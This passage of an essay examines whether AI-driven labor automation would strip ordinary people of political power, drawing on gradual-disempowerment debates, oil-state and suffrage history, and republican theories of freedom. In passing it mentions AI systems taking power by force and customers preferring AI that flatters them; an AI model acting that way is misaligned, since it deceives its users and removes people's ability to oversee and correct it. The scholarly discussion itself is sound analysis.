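Drago and Laine believe competition would make governments worse. A country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, in which MacInnes and colleagues argue that states can choose only among social arrangements that survive competition with other states. For example, bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so small chariot-riding elites dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men,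 and power and wealth then became more evenly spread. MacInnes and colleagues think liberal democracy has done well partly because free and educated people make a country strong, and that a new technology could end that advantage.

The argument assumes that AI will concentrate power as bronze did, but AI might spread power as iron did if it turns out to be cheap and widely available. Drago and Laine accept this possibility, which is why they want people to develop technologies that keep individuals economically useful. They also accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they are much less hopeful about dictatorships. A ruler who builds a welfare state for fear of revolt can take it away once surveillance and armed drones have removed the danger, which is Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem again.

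### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In coups and under neglectful governments, some people gain power at the expense of others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without anyone intending it, because all three would stop depending on people.

Without wages, most people would have less say in what the economy produces. If AI also does the state's work, politicians might still make the formal decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Culture has so far been limited because groups whose beliefs made them unproductive or got them killed tended to lose out to other groups, so the beliefs that survived were at least compatible with human life. Much of this limit would disappear if machines did the work and also produced most of what people read and watch.

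The three changes can reinforce each other. For example, a government that depends on taxes from AI companies may write laws that suit them. The companies then have more money to spend on persuading the public, and a persuaded public is less likely to elect a government that would restrain them. Each step could look sensible to the people who take it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts such a spiral even if every AI system is loyal to its user, because users would keep choosing to hand over more decisions.

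Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that AI replacing human labor would disempower everyone. He argues that wages may disappear, but the income has to go to someone, and by default people own the capital. They can have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than half. People with money would also still shape culture through what they watch and buy, and people visibly harmed by AI content would lose status, which would discourage others from copying them.

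He is most doubtful about the state. A few dozen people might control the leading governments and AI companies, and he sees no reason why they would let themselves lose power. If their AI systems were truthful, they would get plenty of warning. They would also be few enough to reach an agreement, and repeated dealings would make cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI. Because the process would be gradual, he thinks people could respond once they saw it happening, with help from better information and AI.

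This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it offers workers little reassurance. Davidson accepts that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose labor has no value, and that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. The few dozen people in his argument have strong reasons to coordinate to protect themselves, but no similar reason to protect anyone else.

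Kulveit, replying to Davidson, also questions whether formal power would remain real. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer has the say over taxes, or the power to spend the money, that kings had in the thirteenth century. Owners and ministers might likewise keep their titles while AI systems made the decisions. Another participant objected that English kings lost power partly through force. Parliament's side beheaded one and drove out another, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. If the comparison holds, AI systems would have to take power by force somewhere before people elsewhere gave it up peacefully, and a forcible takeover is a much more familiar kind of AI risk.

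Davidson then argued against his own view and found the case for gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. If there were around 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, hundreds of people would have to agree in order to coordinate. To check that another country's AI will keep a bargain, a government might have to inspect how it was trained, and the other country may refuse for fear of giving away its secrets. Companies might also find that customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. Davidson still thinks gradual disempowerment is less likely than a deliberate seizure of power, partly because he expects only a few people to be in charge. Having so few people in charge would make coordination easy, but it would also leave most people out of the agreement.

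Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI once to give everyone capital, then let them spend only the returns, so that their income wouldn't depend on the state every year. A future government would find it harder to confiscate everyone's capital than to cut a payment. But the capital would be safe only as long as the courts protected it. Someone who loses her savings today can rebuild them by working, but if nobody would hire her, a single confiscation could ruin her for life.

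### Is slight generosity enough?

A simpler reason for hope doesn't require people to have any power. If output is vast, the owners of AI could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny fraction of their income, so they would need to be only slightly generous.

Owners could support workers with a small share of their income. If wages in the running example fell to zero, owners would receive the entire $2,000,000 of output per worker. They could pay every worker the old wage of $60,000 with 3 percent of that income, or the doubled wage of $120,000 with 6 percent. If output later rose another tenfold, 0.3 percent would cover the old wage. Even if only the owners of a tenth of the capital cared about others at all, they could fund the old wage with 30 percent of their income and still be very rich.

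The argument also fits what we know about people better than a model in which elites care only about wealth. Many rich people give money away without being threatened. Even a selfish ruler might pay 0.3 percent to avoid watching millions starve.

Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and that international tensions have risen in the richest period in history. But how much generosity would set back a competing state depends on the form it takes. Suppose that a country reinvests half its output and grows by 20 percent a year, and that growth is proportional to investment. If it diverts 3 percent of output from investment to its people every year, it grows by 18.8 percent instead. Compared with a rival that started equally rich and diverts nothing, its economy is 18 percent smaller after 20 years and 40 percent smaller after 50,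 which might be enough to lose a war.

If the country instead pays a fixed $60,000 per worker, the payment soon becomes trivial compared with output, and the economy never falls more than about 6 percent behind. Competition therefore leaves room for a generous fixed allowance but puts much more pressure on a promise to share growth. Workers on such an allowance would live as well as they used to while their share of income shrank toward zero. They would have no protection against rents that rise as everyone else gets richer.

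Binding future rulers is the harder problem. The current owners may be kind, but they can't choose the character of everyone who will inherit or seize their position. If each new ruler has a 95 percent chance of continuing the payments, the chance that the payments survive 20 successions is about 36 percent. People without leverage can't restart them, so a single ungenerous ruler may end them for good. A ruler could also stop them for reasons other than greed. Davidson imagines the spread of "successionism", the belief that AI should take humanity's place. Someone who holds that belief might see even 0.3 percent as a waste.

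AI might make promises easier to keep. Trammell and Patel note that people may be able to commit an AI system to a policy more firmly than they can commit themselves. A ruler could in principle put such a system in charge of the payments, but it would bind the ruler's successors only if it could resist their attempts to switch it off. Davidson points out that such strong commitments could require giving AI full military power, which people would be reluctant to do.

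In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites extend the vote only because nobody believes their promises, so a reliable way to commit would also remove their need to do so. In the example with 80 poor people, an elite whose promises were believable could prevent revolution by guaranteeing each of them slightly more than $62,500 a year. That income would be secure but $7,500 lower than under democracy.

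## What happened where governments did not need people's work or taxes?

Many governments have relied for decades on revenue from oil fields that employ very few people, so their history is a partial test of Drago and Laine's comparison between AI and oil.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran the first statistical test of that question across many countries, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured oil dependence by fuel exports as a share of GDP. Countries that depended more on oil became less democratic over the next five years than less dependent countries with similar incomes, religions and political histories. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Angola, the predicted loss was 1.5 points on a 10-point democracy scale.

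Ross considers several reasons why oil might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to ask how it spends the money. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or pay for a larger security force. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as better education and more specialized jobs, that tend to make people demand a say. Exports of food and other farm products did not have the same antidemocratic effect. Farming employs far more people than oil does, and most of the money goes to private sellers, so this result fits the idea that it matters whether a government needs people.

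But Kuwait differs from other countries in more than its oil. When Ross controlled for other distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used this second kind of comparison, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history. They collected data on 163 countries going back as far as 1800 and found no sign that oil harmed democracy. If anything, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy tended to decline as resource income rose in only eight, and tended to increase in 19.

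Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries provide little evidence, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also took most of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it.

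Andersen and Ross also object to studying only the 53 resource-rich countries. Many of these countries became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. A researcher who looks only at the oil states will miss this difference and can't judge how oil affected democracy.

Missing data explain some of the remaining disagreement. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, so Ross's original sample left out many of them, including poor ones without oil that counted against his theory. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall estimated the missing values from the rest of the data. The effect of oil that Ross had found shrank to less than a quarter of its original size, and it lost statistical significance once Lall allowed for differences between regions. Yet the same correction supported Andersen and Ross's finding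 that oil has harmed democracy since the nationalizations.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Within about ten years of the peak, government revenue had fallen by roughly 10 percent of GDP. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, but these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

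Here are the main estimates on a 100-point scale, although the last one uses a different index of democracy:

| Study | Comparison | Change in democracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | 113 states, 1971–1997; one standard deviation more oil dependence | −4.9 after five years |
| Haber and Menaldo | 163 countries, 1800–2006; more oil income per person | Slightly positive |
| Andersen and Ross | The same data, after the early 1980s; $2,618 more oil income per person | −1.0 to −4.7 after five years, depending on the starting year |
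| Andersen and colleagues | 36 countries past their peak in oil production | +9 after 15 years |

These effects are modest, and some researchers still find none. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. But *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled many earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy overall, which varied a lot by region and by the kind of institutions a country had.

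Other events could also explain the timing of the change. The Soviet bloc, which included many countries with little oil, collapsed soon after the governments of oil states became rich, and the Gulf monarchies had American protection. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change. Oil money has probably helped dictators survive since about 1980, but it is less clear whether it also undermines democracies. Lall finds that it has done so since 1980, while other studies that Andersen and Ross cite find no average effect on democracies.

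If this argument about nationalization is right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. Private companies collect them now, as they did with oil before the 1970s. A state that took over the AI companies, or taxed them heavily enough to support everyone, would have the money to look after its citizens but would also have less need of their work and taxes.

### The Gulf monarchies and Norway

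Many citizens of the Gulf monarchies have government jobs, subsidized housing and free health care, and pay no income tax. In return, they have little say in government. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 out of 100 for freedom overall and 5 out of 40 for political rights. Political parties are illegal, and seven hereditary rulers have final authority over everything. In 2025 a UAE court upheld the sentences of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026).

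Gulf rulers do not ignore their citizens, though. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600 at the time, and more than a year of free basic food. These governments didn't need their citizens' taxes, but they still feared unrest. Bahrain, which had less money to spend, put down its protests by force with help from Saudi troops.

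Kuwait's citizens once had real influence, even though oil meant that their rulers did not need their taxes. Their parliament was among the strongest elected bodies in the Gulf. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the rulers needed allies. Leading members of the ruling family decided that letting more people take part in politics would improve Kuwait's standing abroad and give it democratic legitimacy in another crisis, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. The children of naturalized citizens gained full political rights in 1994, and women gained them in 2005.

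Kuwait's new emir dissolved parliament in May 2024 and began taking away people's citizenship, which they need to receive welfare benefits. Sergie (2026) reports in *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown* that the state had run deficits for much of the previous decade and was spending 80 percent of its budget on subsidies and salaries. The interior minister defended the changes partly as a way to stop people from abusing those benefits. New Lines Magazine counted 71,059 people who had lost their citizenship by mid-April 2026, or 4.6 percent of all citizens, not including many of their dependents. Almost 32,000 of those counted were women who had given up another nationality when they married Kuwaitis.

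In August 2026, the government also barred naturalized citizens from voting, according to Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026). The government says that those who lost their citizenship had obtained it by fraud or held a second nationality, while rights groups say it also targeted political opponents. Most Kuwaitis still live comfortably, but they no longer have a parliament that could object if the government cut their benefits.

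The bargain between Gulf rulers and their citizens also excludes most of the people who live there. Noncitizens make up the overwhelming majority of the population of the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. The economy would stop without them, yet they have almost no political influence. In much of the Gulf, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer, who can usually find a replacement from another poor country. To have influence, workers who are indispensable as a group must therefore also be hard to replace individually or able to act together, and the Gulf states make it very difficult for migrants to organize.

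Norway had parliamentary government by 1884, votes for all men by 1898 and votes for women by 1913, long before it found its first large oil field in 1969. It remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. Other evidence suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before oil. Masi and Ricciuti studied 12 countries with giant oil discoveries and compared each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had made no such discovery. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already very democratic. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014. Oil appeared to harm democracy when they did not account for the institutions those countries already had.

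Strong institutions may not be the only protection. Timor-Leste was poor and had weak institutions when it became one of the world's most oil-dependent countries, but it has remained democratic. Its main parties believed in democracy, and none could dominate the others. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico both became democracies at the end of the last century despite being major oil producers.

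### When elites feared or needed ordinary people

The reverse happened in nineteenth-century Europe, where ordinary people gained political influence as governments and employers came to depend on them more. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this in 2014 with data on European countries from 1820 to 1938. Unrest at home is a poor measure of the threat, since people may protest because they already expect reform. Aidt and Jensen therefore used revolutionary events in neighboring countries, which could alarm a government whatever its own plans were. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after such events. They also found some evidence that war led to reform. But revolutions abroad can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and the data can't fully separate the two.

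Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. In 1830 and 1831, farm laborers in southern England rioted and smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each English constituency and found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831.

These laborers had become less necessary to their employers, but they still influenced politics by frightening people. They gained little from it, because the act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men, and most farm laborers could not vote until 1884.

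Other economists doubt that fear was the main cause. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would change what politicians offered. A politician with few voters can win by doing favors for some of them, but one with many voters has to offer things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Britain's growing cities badly needed such services, and local spending on public health did rise after the vote expanded. Competition between parties also played a part. In 1867, a Conservative government gave the vote to many urban workers, partly hoping to win their support. Large crowds had forced their way into London's Hyde Park to demand reform the year before, so historians can cite the 1867 law as evidence for either explanation.

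Military service gave people another claim to the vote. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote" after the country introduced conscription in 1901, and nearly all Swedish men gained the vote within the decade. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, along with many women over 30. Politicians praised women's work in the war, but most of the women who had worked in weapons factories were under 30 and had to wait another ten years. Women had also done indispensable work for centuries before they could vote. Being needed evidently helped groups that were already organized press their claim, but it did not guarantee them the vote.

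The link between governments' need for people and taxes on the rich is stronger. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage collected top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. They compared rates before and after countries extended the vote or fought a war in which at least 2 percent of the population served in the military. Extending the vote had little effect, while fighting a war with a mass army raised the top rate sharply. Income taxes followed a similar pattern. The top rate in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

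Scheve and Stasavage argue that wartime governments taxed the rich more heavily, rather than borrowing more or raising taxes on ordinary people, because conscription changed people's idea of fairness. If the state forced poor men to risk their lives while factory owners got rich from military contracts, it seemed only fair to take some of the owners' wealth too. This argument lost force as those wars receded into the past and armies came to rely on advanced weapons instead of millions of conscripts. Fear of communism after the Russian Revolution of 1917 may also have made the rich more willing to pay, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the First World War.

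In these countries, poor people had the vote for years without taxing large fortunes heavily. That changed when the state needed them to fight. This history gives reason to doubt that the vote alone would produce generous redistribution from the owners of AI.

### Why pensioners keep their benefits

Retirees seem to contradict this. No country drafts them, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell explains how they became so influential in the United States.

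Older Americans were often poor in the 1950s and not especially active in politics. As Social Security (the national pension program) grew, it gave them the money to take part and, because they could afford to retire, the time. It also gave them a shared interest to defend, which helped groups such as AARP, now with tens of millions of members, recruit them. Richer people are more active in most areas of politics, but poorer retirees are more active on Social Security because they depend on it most. In the 2020 presidential election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24.

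Retirees have used this influence effectively. In 1981, President Reagan proposed a steep cut in Social Security benefits for people who retired early. The public reaction was so hostile that the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. When the program was about to run out of money two years later, Congress did make cuts, but it spared current retirees most of the loss. It delayed one cost-of-living increase by six months and taxed some of the benefits of richer retirees. The much larger change, raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67, applied only to people 45 or younger.

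Not every group that lives on public money can do this. Campbell contrasts retirees with recipients of cash welfare, most of them poor single mothers. The welfare recipients were fewer and seldom voted, and many Americans thought they didn't deserve the money. Congress ended their legal right to benefits in 1996. Paid work helped retirees indirectly, because they could say they had earned their pensions through a lifetime of payroll taxes. Franklin Roosevelt had designed the system so that they could, and he reportedly said that with those taxes in place, "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future benefits, so pensioners depend on their political strength.

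Someone who has never had a job because machines do the work could not claim to have earned a pension in this way. But she might be in a better position than welfare recipients were in 1996, because nearly everyone would receive the same payments and have a reason to defend them.

### Whose preferences does US policy follow?

Retirees care intensely about one program. On most issues, voters are less united, and there is evidence that American policy follows the preferences of richer people.

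In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also measured support and opposition among powerful interest groups, then checked whether the change happened within four years.

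On their own, the opinions of average citizens predicted policy fairly well. But once Gilens and Page included the other two groups, the estimated influence of average citizens fell almost to zero, while that of the affluent remained large. The government adopted about 18 percent of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favored, and about 45 percent of those that four fifths favored.

Omar Bashir objected in 2015 that this method can easily miss the influence of ordinary people, because middle-income and affluent Americans agree so often that their influence is hard to separate statistically. When he simulated a political system with the same pattern of opinions, the method tended to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. The statistical model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so even the affluent were far from being in control.

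J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the affluent and middle-income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got their way on 53 percent of these, and the middle-income group on 47 percent.

Peter Enns also objected that a government that listened only to the affluent would still give middle-income people much of what they wanted. Even where the affluent support a policy more than middle-income people do, both groups tend to rank policies in much the same order, and their opinions usually move in the same direction over time. Gilens replied that this is "democracy by coincidence", in which people get what they want only as long as someone more powerful happens to want it too.

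The difference may not matter much to the average voter today, but it would if AI made the interests of rich and middle-income households diverge. Like a middle-income household, a household at the 90th percentile still lives mainly on its salary, sends children to school and worries about layoffs. If rich households lived on shares in AI companies and everyone else lived on government payments, the two groups might disagree about taxes far more often than they did between 1981 and 2002. We would then find out how much influence the average voter has when richer households want something different.

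### How far the comparisons hold

None of these cases is a world in which most people are not needed, but each resembles one in some way:

| Case | What is similar | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf citizens | The state can pay for their comfort without their taxes or most of their work | The state still needs millions of foreign workers, and its income depends on selling oil abroad |
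| Norway | A democracy received a huge income from something that employs few people | Norwegians still did most of the country's work and paid high taxes |
| New voters in Europe | They had little formal power and faced a rich elite | The elite needed them as workers and, increasingly, as soldiers |
| American retirees | They do little paid work and many live on public payments | They are a minority, they once worked, and today's workers expect to retire too |
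| Middle-income American voters | They compete for influence with much richer people | Employers still need their labor, and most richer people also live on wages |

Norway offers only limited reassurance because its government, despite having plenty of oil money, could not have run the country without its people. In 1995, fuel exports equaled 13 percent of Norway's GDP, compared with 46 percent of Kuwait's.

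The Gulf could be too pessimistic a comparison, because its rulers already held nearly all the power when the oil money arrived. Oil is also unusually easy for a small group to control, since it comes from a few places that soldiers can guard, while AI might be more widely spread. But the comparison could also be too optimistic. Oil runs out, and Andersen and colleagues found that governments became more accountable as their revenue fell, but income from AI might never fall like that. Oil states have also always traded with countries that needed their own people's work or taxes and were often democratic. Those countries gave dissidents somewhere to flee to, and gave rulers such as Kuwait's a reason to care how they looked abroad.

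The closest match may be Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people. After it became independent in 1968, phosphate mining made it one of the richest countries per person. Foreign workers did most of the mining, and Nauruans paid no income tax. Nauruans kept their elections and often changed their government, but successive governments wasted most of the money on bad investments before the phosphate ran low.

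## Is losing relative power a harm to people who are better off?

Suppose a country avoids Nauru's mistakes and its people stay rich, even though nobody needs their work. They could still have much less power relative to the owners of AI, or to AI systems, than they do today. Economics alone can't settle whether that would harm them, because the answer also depends on what makes a life go well.

### Barnett's aristocrats

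Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, argues that a peaceful loss of power need not be bad. He compares humanity with the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled most governments before industrialization, then gradually lost its dominance over the next century or two. Some aristocrats became industrialists and profited greatly, and most people outside the aristocracy became better off. Barnett adapted the comparison from Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which uses the same history as a warning.

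His argument has four premises:

1. The economy is not zero-sum, so a group's share of wealth and influence can shrink while its members get richer.
2. What matters is how individuals fare. A particular aristocrat could gain from a change that weakened his class.
3. Everyone's interests count equally, whatever group they belong to. Barnett includes AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and compares them to children who grow up and take over from their parents.
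4. The change is peaceful and lawful. People keep their property and can live on it, as retirees do now.

The third premise supports a different conclusion from the others. If AI systems have interests, their gains might outweigh some human losses, and the change could be good overall. But the change could still harm the people who lose, just as an aristocrat who went bankrupt gained nothing from a weaver's better diet. To show that people themselves would be no worse off, Barnett has to rely on the other three premises.

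One reader asked whether, in that case, he could have all of Barnett's possessions. People who care enough about whoever takes over will approve of the takeover, but the new rulers may not care about them in return.

### Who gains the power?

Warnings about lost power often combine three different losses:

| Who loses power | Who gains it | Would owning shares prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Owners of capital | Yes, for workers who own enough of them |
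| Most people, including small shareholders | A few executives and officials | Not by itself, because others run the companies and the government |
| Everyone, including the richest owners | AI systems | Only while the systems act for their owners |

In the running example, workers lose power to owners. A coup by people who control an AI army would take power from most owners as well. Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has focused on a small group of people gaining power, and add that much of that power could pass to AI systems instead.

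Barnett's comparison best fits a shift of power from humans to AIs, because industrialization moved power from a small elite to a much larger number of people, and AI systems could become far more numerous than humans. When workers lose power to owners, power moves from many people to fewer. Someone who cares about everyone impartially has no reason to welcome that unless the workers gain something else in return.

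### How much risk is a higher income worth?

The most common reply to Barnett is that people need influence to protect everything else they have, because someone could later take the abundance away. The strength of this reply depends on how likely that is.

Suppose a worker can choose between $60,000 a year that she can defend and $120,000 a year that others could cut off permanently. If she discounts future income by 3 percent a year, the larger income is worth more on average only if the chance of losing it is below 3 percent a year. At 3 percent, she would have about an even chance of losing it within 23 years. This calculation overstates the value of the larger income, because having no income hurts far more than a second $60,000 helps. If she cares as much about her grandchildren's income as her own, she should accept hardly any risk of a permanent loss.

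Barnett thinks the law could keep the risk small. Each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet few people fear that everyone else will rob them. But people today can rely on judges, police officers and neighbors who want the same protection for themselves and have some power to insist on it. If ordinary people had no leverage, they could do little to protect one another. A critic of Barnett raised a similar doubt, asking whether chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their habitat.

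The law would protect ordinary people better if powerful people or AI systems needed it too. If the same rules cover AI companies' assets and a pensioner's shares, a government that seizes her shares will alarm all those companies. The risk would also be smaller if the powerful gave up very little by leaving people alone, or if people could notice early violations and reverse them. None of these conditions requires ordinary people to be as powerful as the owners of AI.

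### What did the aristocrats keep?

British aristocrats declined gently. They kept their estates, courts that enforced their property rights, and their own house of Parliament. These protections weakened slowly. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911, and most hereditary peers lost their seats in 1999. The top rate of tax on large estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 80 percent after the Second World War.

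Others fared much worse. French revolutionaries declared property sacred in 1789, but by 1793 they had abolished the payments that peasants owed to their lords, without compensation. They could protect property in general and still deny that protection to one group. In Russia, the Bolsheviks took the nobility's land in 1917.

In the discussion of Millidge's post, one reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still very rich. Another replied that this counts only the families who kept their position. By an estimate quoted there, Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, while England and Scotland together had only 322 peers in 1707. Neither Barnett nor Millidge gives figures for how nobles as a whole fared, so the history is weak evidence that people who lose power usually get richer.

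People under transformative AI would be less protected than British aristocrats were in some ways and more protected in others. The aristocrats began with most of the country's capital. Most workers' main asset is their ability to work, and courts can't stop that ability from losing market value. But aristocrats were a small minority who lost influence as other people gained the vote, whereas ordinary people already make up most of the electorate. They could keep that advantage as long as AI systems, which can be copied in minutes, don't get the vote.

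Aristocrats could also join the people who were replacing them. A duke's son could invest in a railway, manage a bank or marry a manufacturer's daughter. Barnett suggests that people could eventually join the AIs by uploading themselves to computers, but nobody knows how to do that.

### If people own the AI systems

Davidson suggests that humanity might avoid losing power to AI systems simply by owning them and keeping the income. Rob Wiblin put this objection to David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025.

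Duvenaud would welcome arrangements that guarantee people the income, but thinks such arrangements would be more fragile than they seem. English aristocrats owned land, had political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs. They still mostly missed out on the new wealth, and as far as he knows ended up slightly poorer. People could likewise legally own an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's without producing anything in it or making its decisions. They would then depend on whoever ran it to keep respecting their ownership.

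Existing owners might also hold the wrong assets. When Duvenaud spoke, several leading AI companies were private, so ordinary investors who expected AI to succeed could not buy shares in them directly. Millidge makes a similar point about the Industrial Revolution, when most of the growth went to new firms. If existing owners miss even part of the new wealth in each economic generation, their share of total wealth keeps shrinking.

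Their living standards need not fall, though. Suppose the economy doubles in each generation and the original owners keep 60 percent of their previous share each time. After ten generations, they own only 0.6 percent of the economy but are about six times as rich as at the start. If they keep only 40 percent, they lose almost nine tenths of their wealth, even though the economy has grown a thousandfold. Barnett's optimism therefore depends on people's share shrinking more slowly than the economy grows.

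Another reader of Millidge's post noted that owners of AI would have an advantage the aristocrats lacked if their AI systems served them faithfully. It would be as if an aristocrat who held a tenth of the capital also had a tenth of the industrialists and workers devoted to making him richer. This would greatly reduce the danger that managers outwit the owners, but it would not help people who own no AI.

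Duvenaud expects more trouble later. He doubts that society's most productive and persuasive beings would remain without legal rights forever. After enough growth, land or energy would also become scarce. A family living comfortably on an acre might then seem to be wasting resources that could support millions of digital minds, and a property tax could legally force the family to sell the land.

Wiblin replied that the Earth is a tiny part of the resources in space, so leaving much of it to humans would mean giving up very little. Duvenaud answered that someone has to be able to make that promise on everyone's behalf. He compared this to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city, who may be safe if one government protects the forest. If nobody is in charge, whoever lives next to the last trees has a good reason to cut them down. He conceded that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people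 would fail to keep even a small income forever. His examples are good reasons not to rely on ownership alone, but they don't show how likely ownership is to fail.

### Living at someone else's discretion

People who lose relative power might lose something valuable in itself, even if nobody ever takes anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity would suffer an enormous loss if it could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose, even if quality of life did not fall.

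The philosopher Philip Pettit offers another reason. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes a person as dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices more or less at will. Freedom as **non-domination** means nobody has such power over the choices that matter most in her society, such as what to say, where to live and whom to associate with. Pettit explains in Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free* that the Romans illustrated the idea with a slave whose master is kind and so gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The slave is still unfree because he can do these things only while his master lets him.

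Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but chooses not to. To judge whether people have enough protection, he asks whether they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone's power over them.

By this standard, a government that could stop a critic's income at will dominates her, even if it pays her generously all her life. But a rich population that has lost relative power is not necessarily dominated. If the law guarantees everyone the same income and citizens effectively control the law, nobody has to please an official to get paid. Some people might become freer, because a worker with a secure income could leave a domineering boss.

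People may find it harder to keep control of AI systems that are far more capable than they are. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI governor would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions. To do so, citizens would have to recognize when the system was acting arbitrarily, and they might be unable to. Rost doubts that better institutions alone could solve this.

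Pettit's account does not condemn every inequality of power. A billionaire may have far more influence over elections and markets than a worker without being able to interfere in the worker's own choices. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to these inequalities as well, because they can place one person beneath another. But Pettit describes Kolodny's view as applying only between individual human beings. On that reading, it could cover workers who fall behind owners, but not humanity falling behind AI systems.

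How much all this should count against higher living standards is a matter of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes non-domination as one good among others that it can conflict with. Someone with a sick child might reasonably give up their independence to a kind master who has a cure the child would otherwise go without.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, raises the more basic objection that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could control him together, though none could do it alone. All three are kind and leave him alone, but Simpson argues that he still does as he likes only by their joint permission. Anyone who lives among other people is in the same position, since enough of them could always gang up on her. Public control of the government doesn't help,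 because a public strong enough to restrain a government is strong enough to overpower any one citizen. If Simpson is right, people never had this freedom, so AI can't take it away from them.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer that people who could gang up in theory often can't in practice. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening, where any two of her neighbors could overpower her together. Even if two of them wanted to, each would have to know that the other did too, and they would need a plan. Just asking a neighbor to join in would be dangerous. In contrast, white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would help throw him out. They dominated him even if nobody told him to leave.

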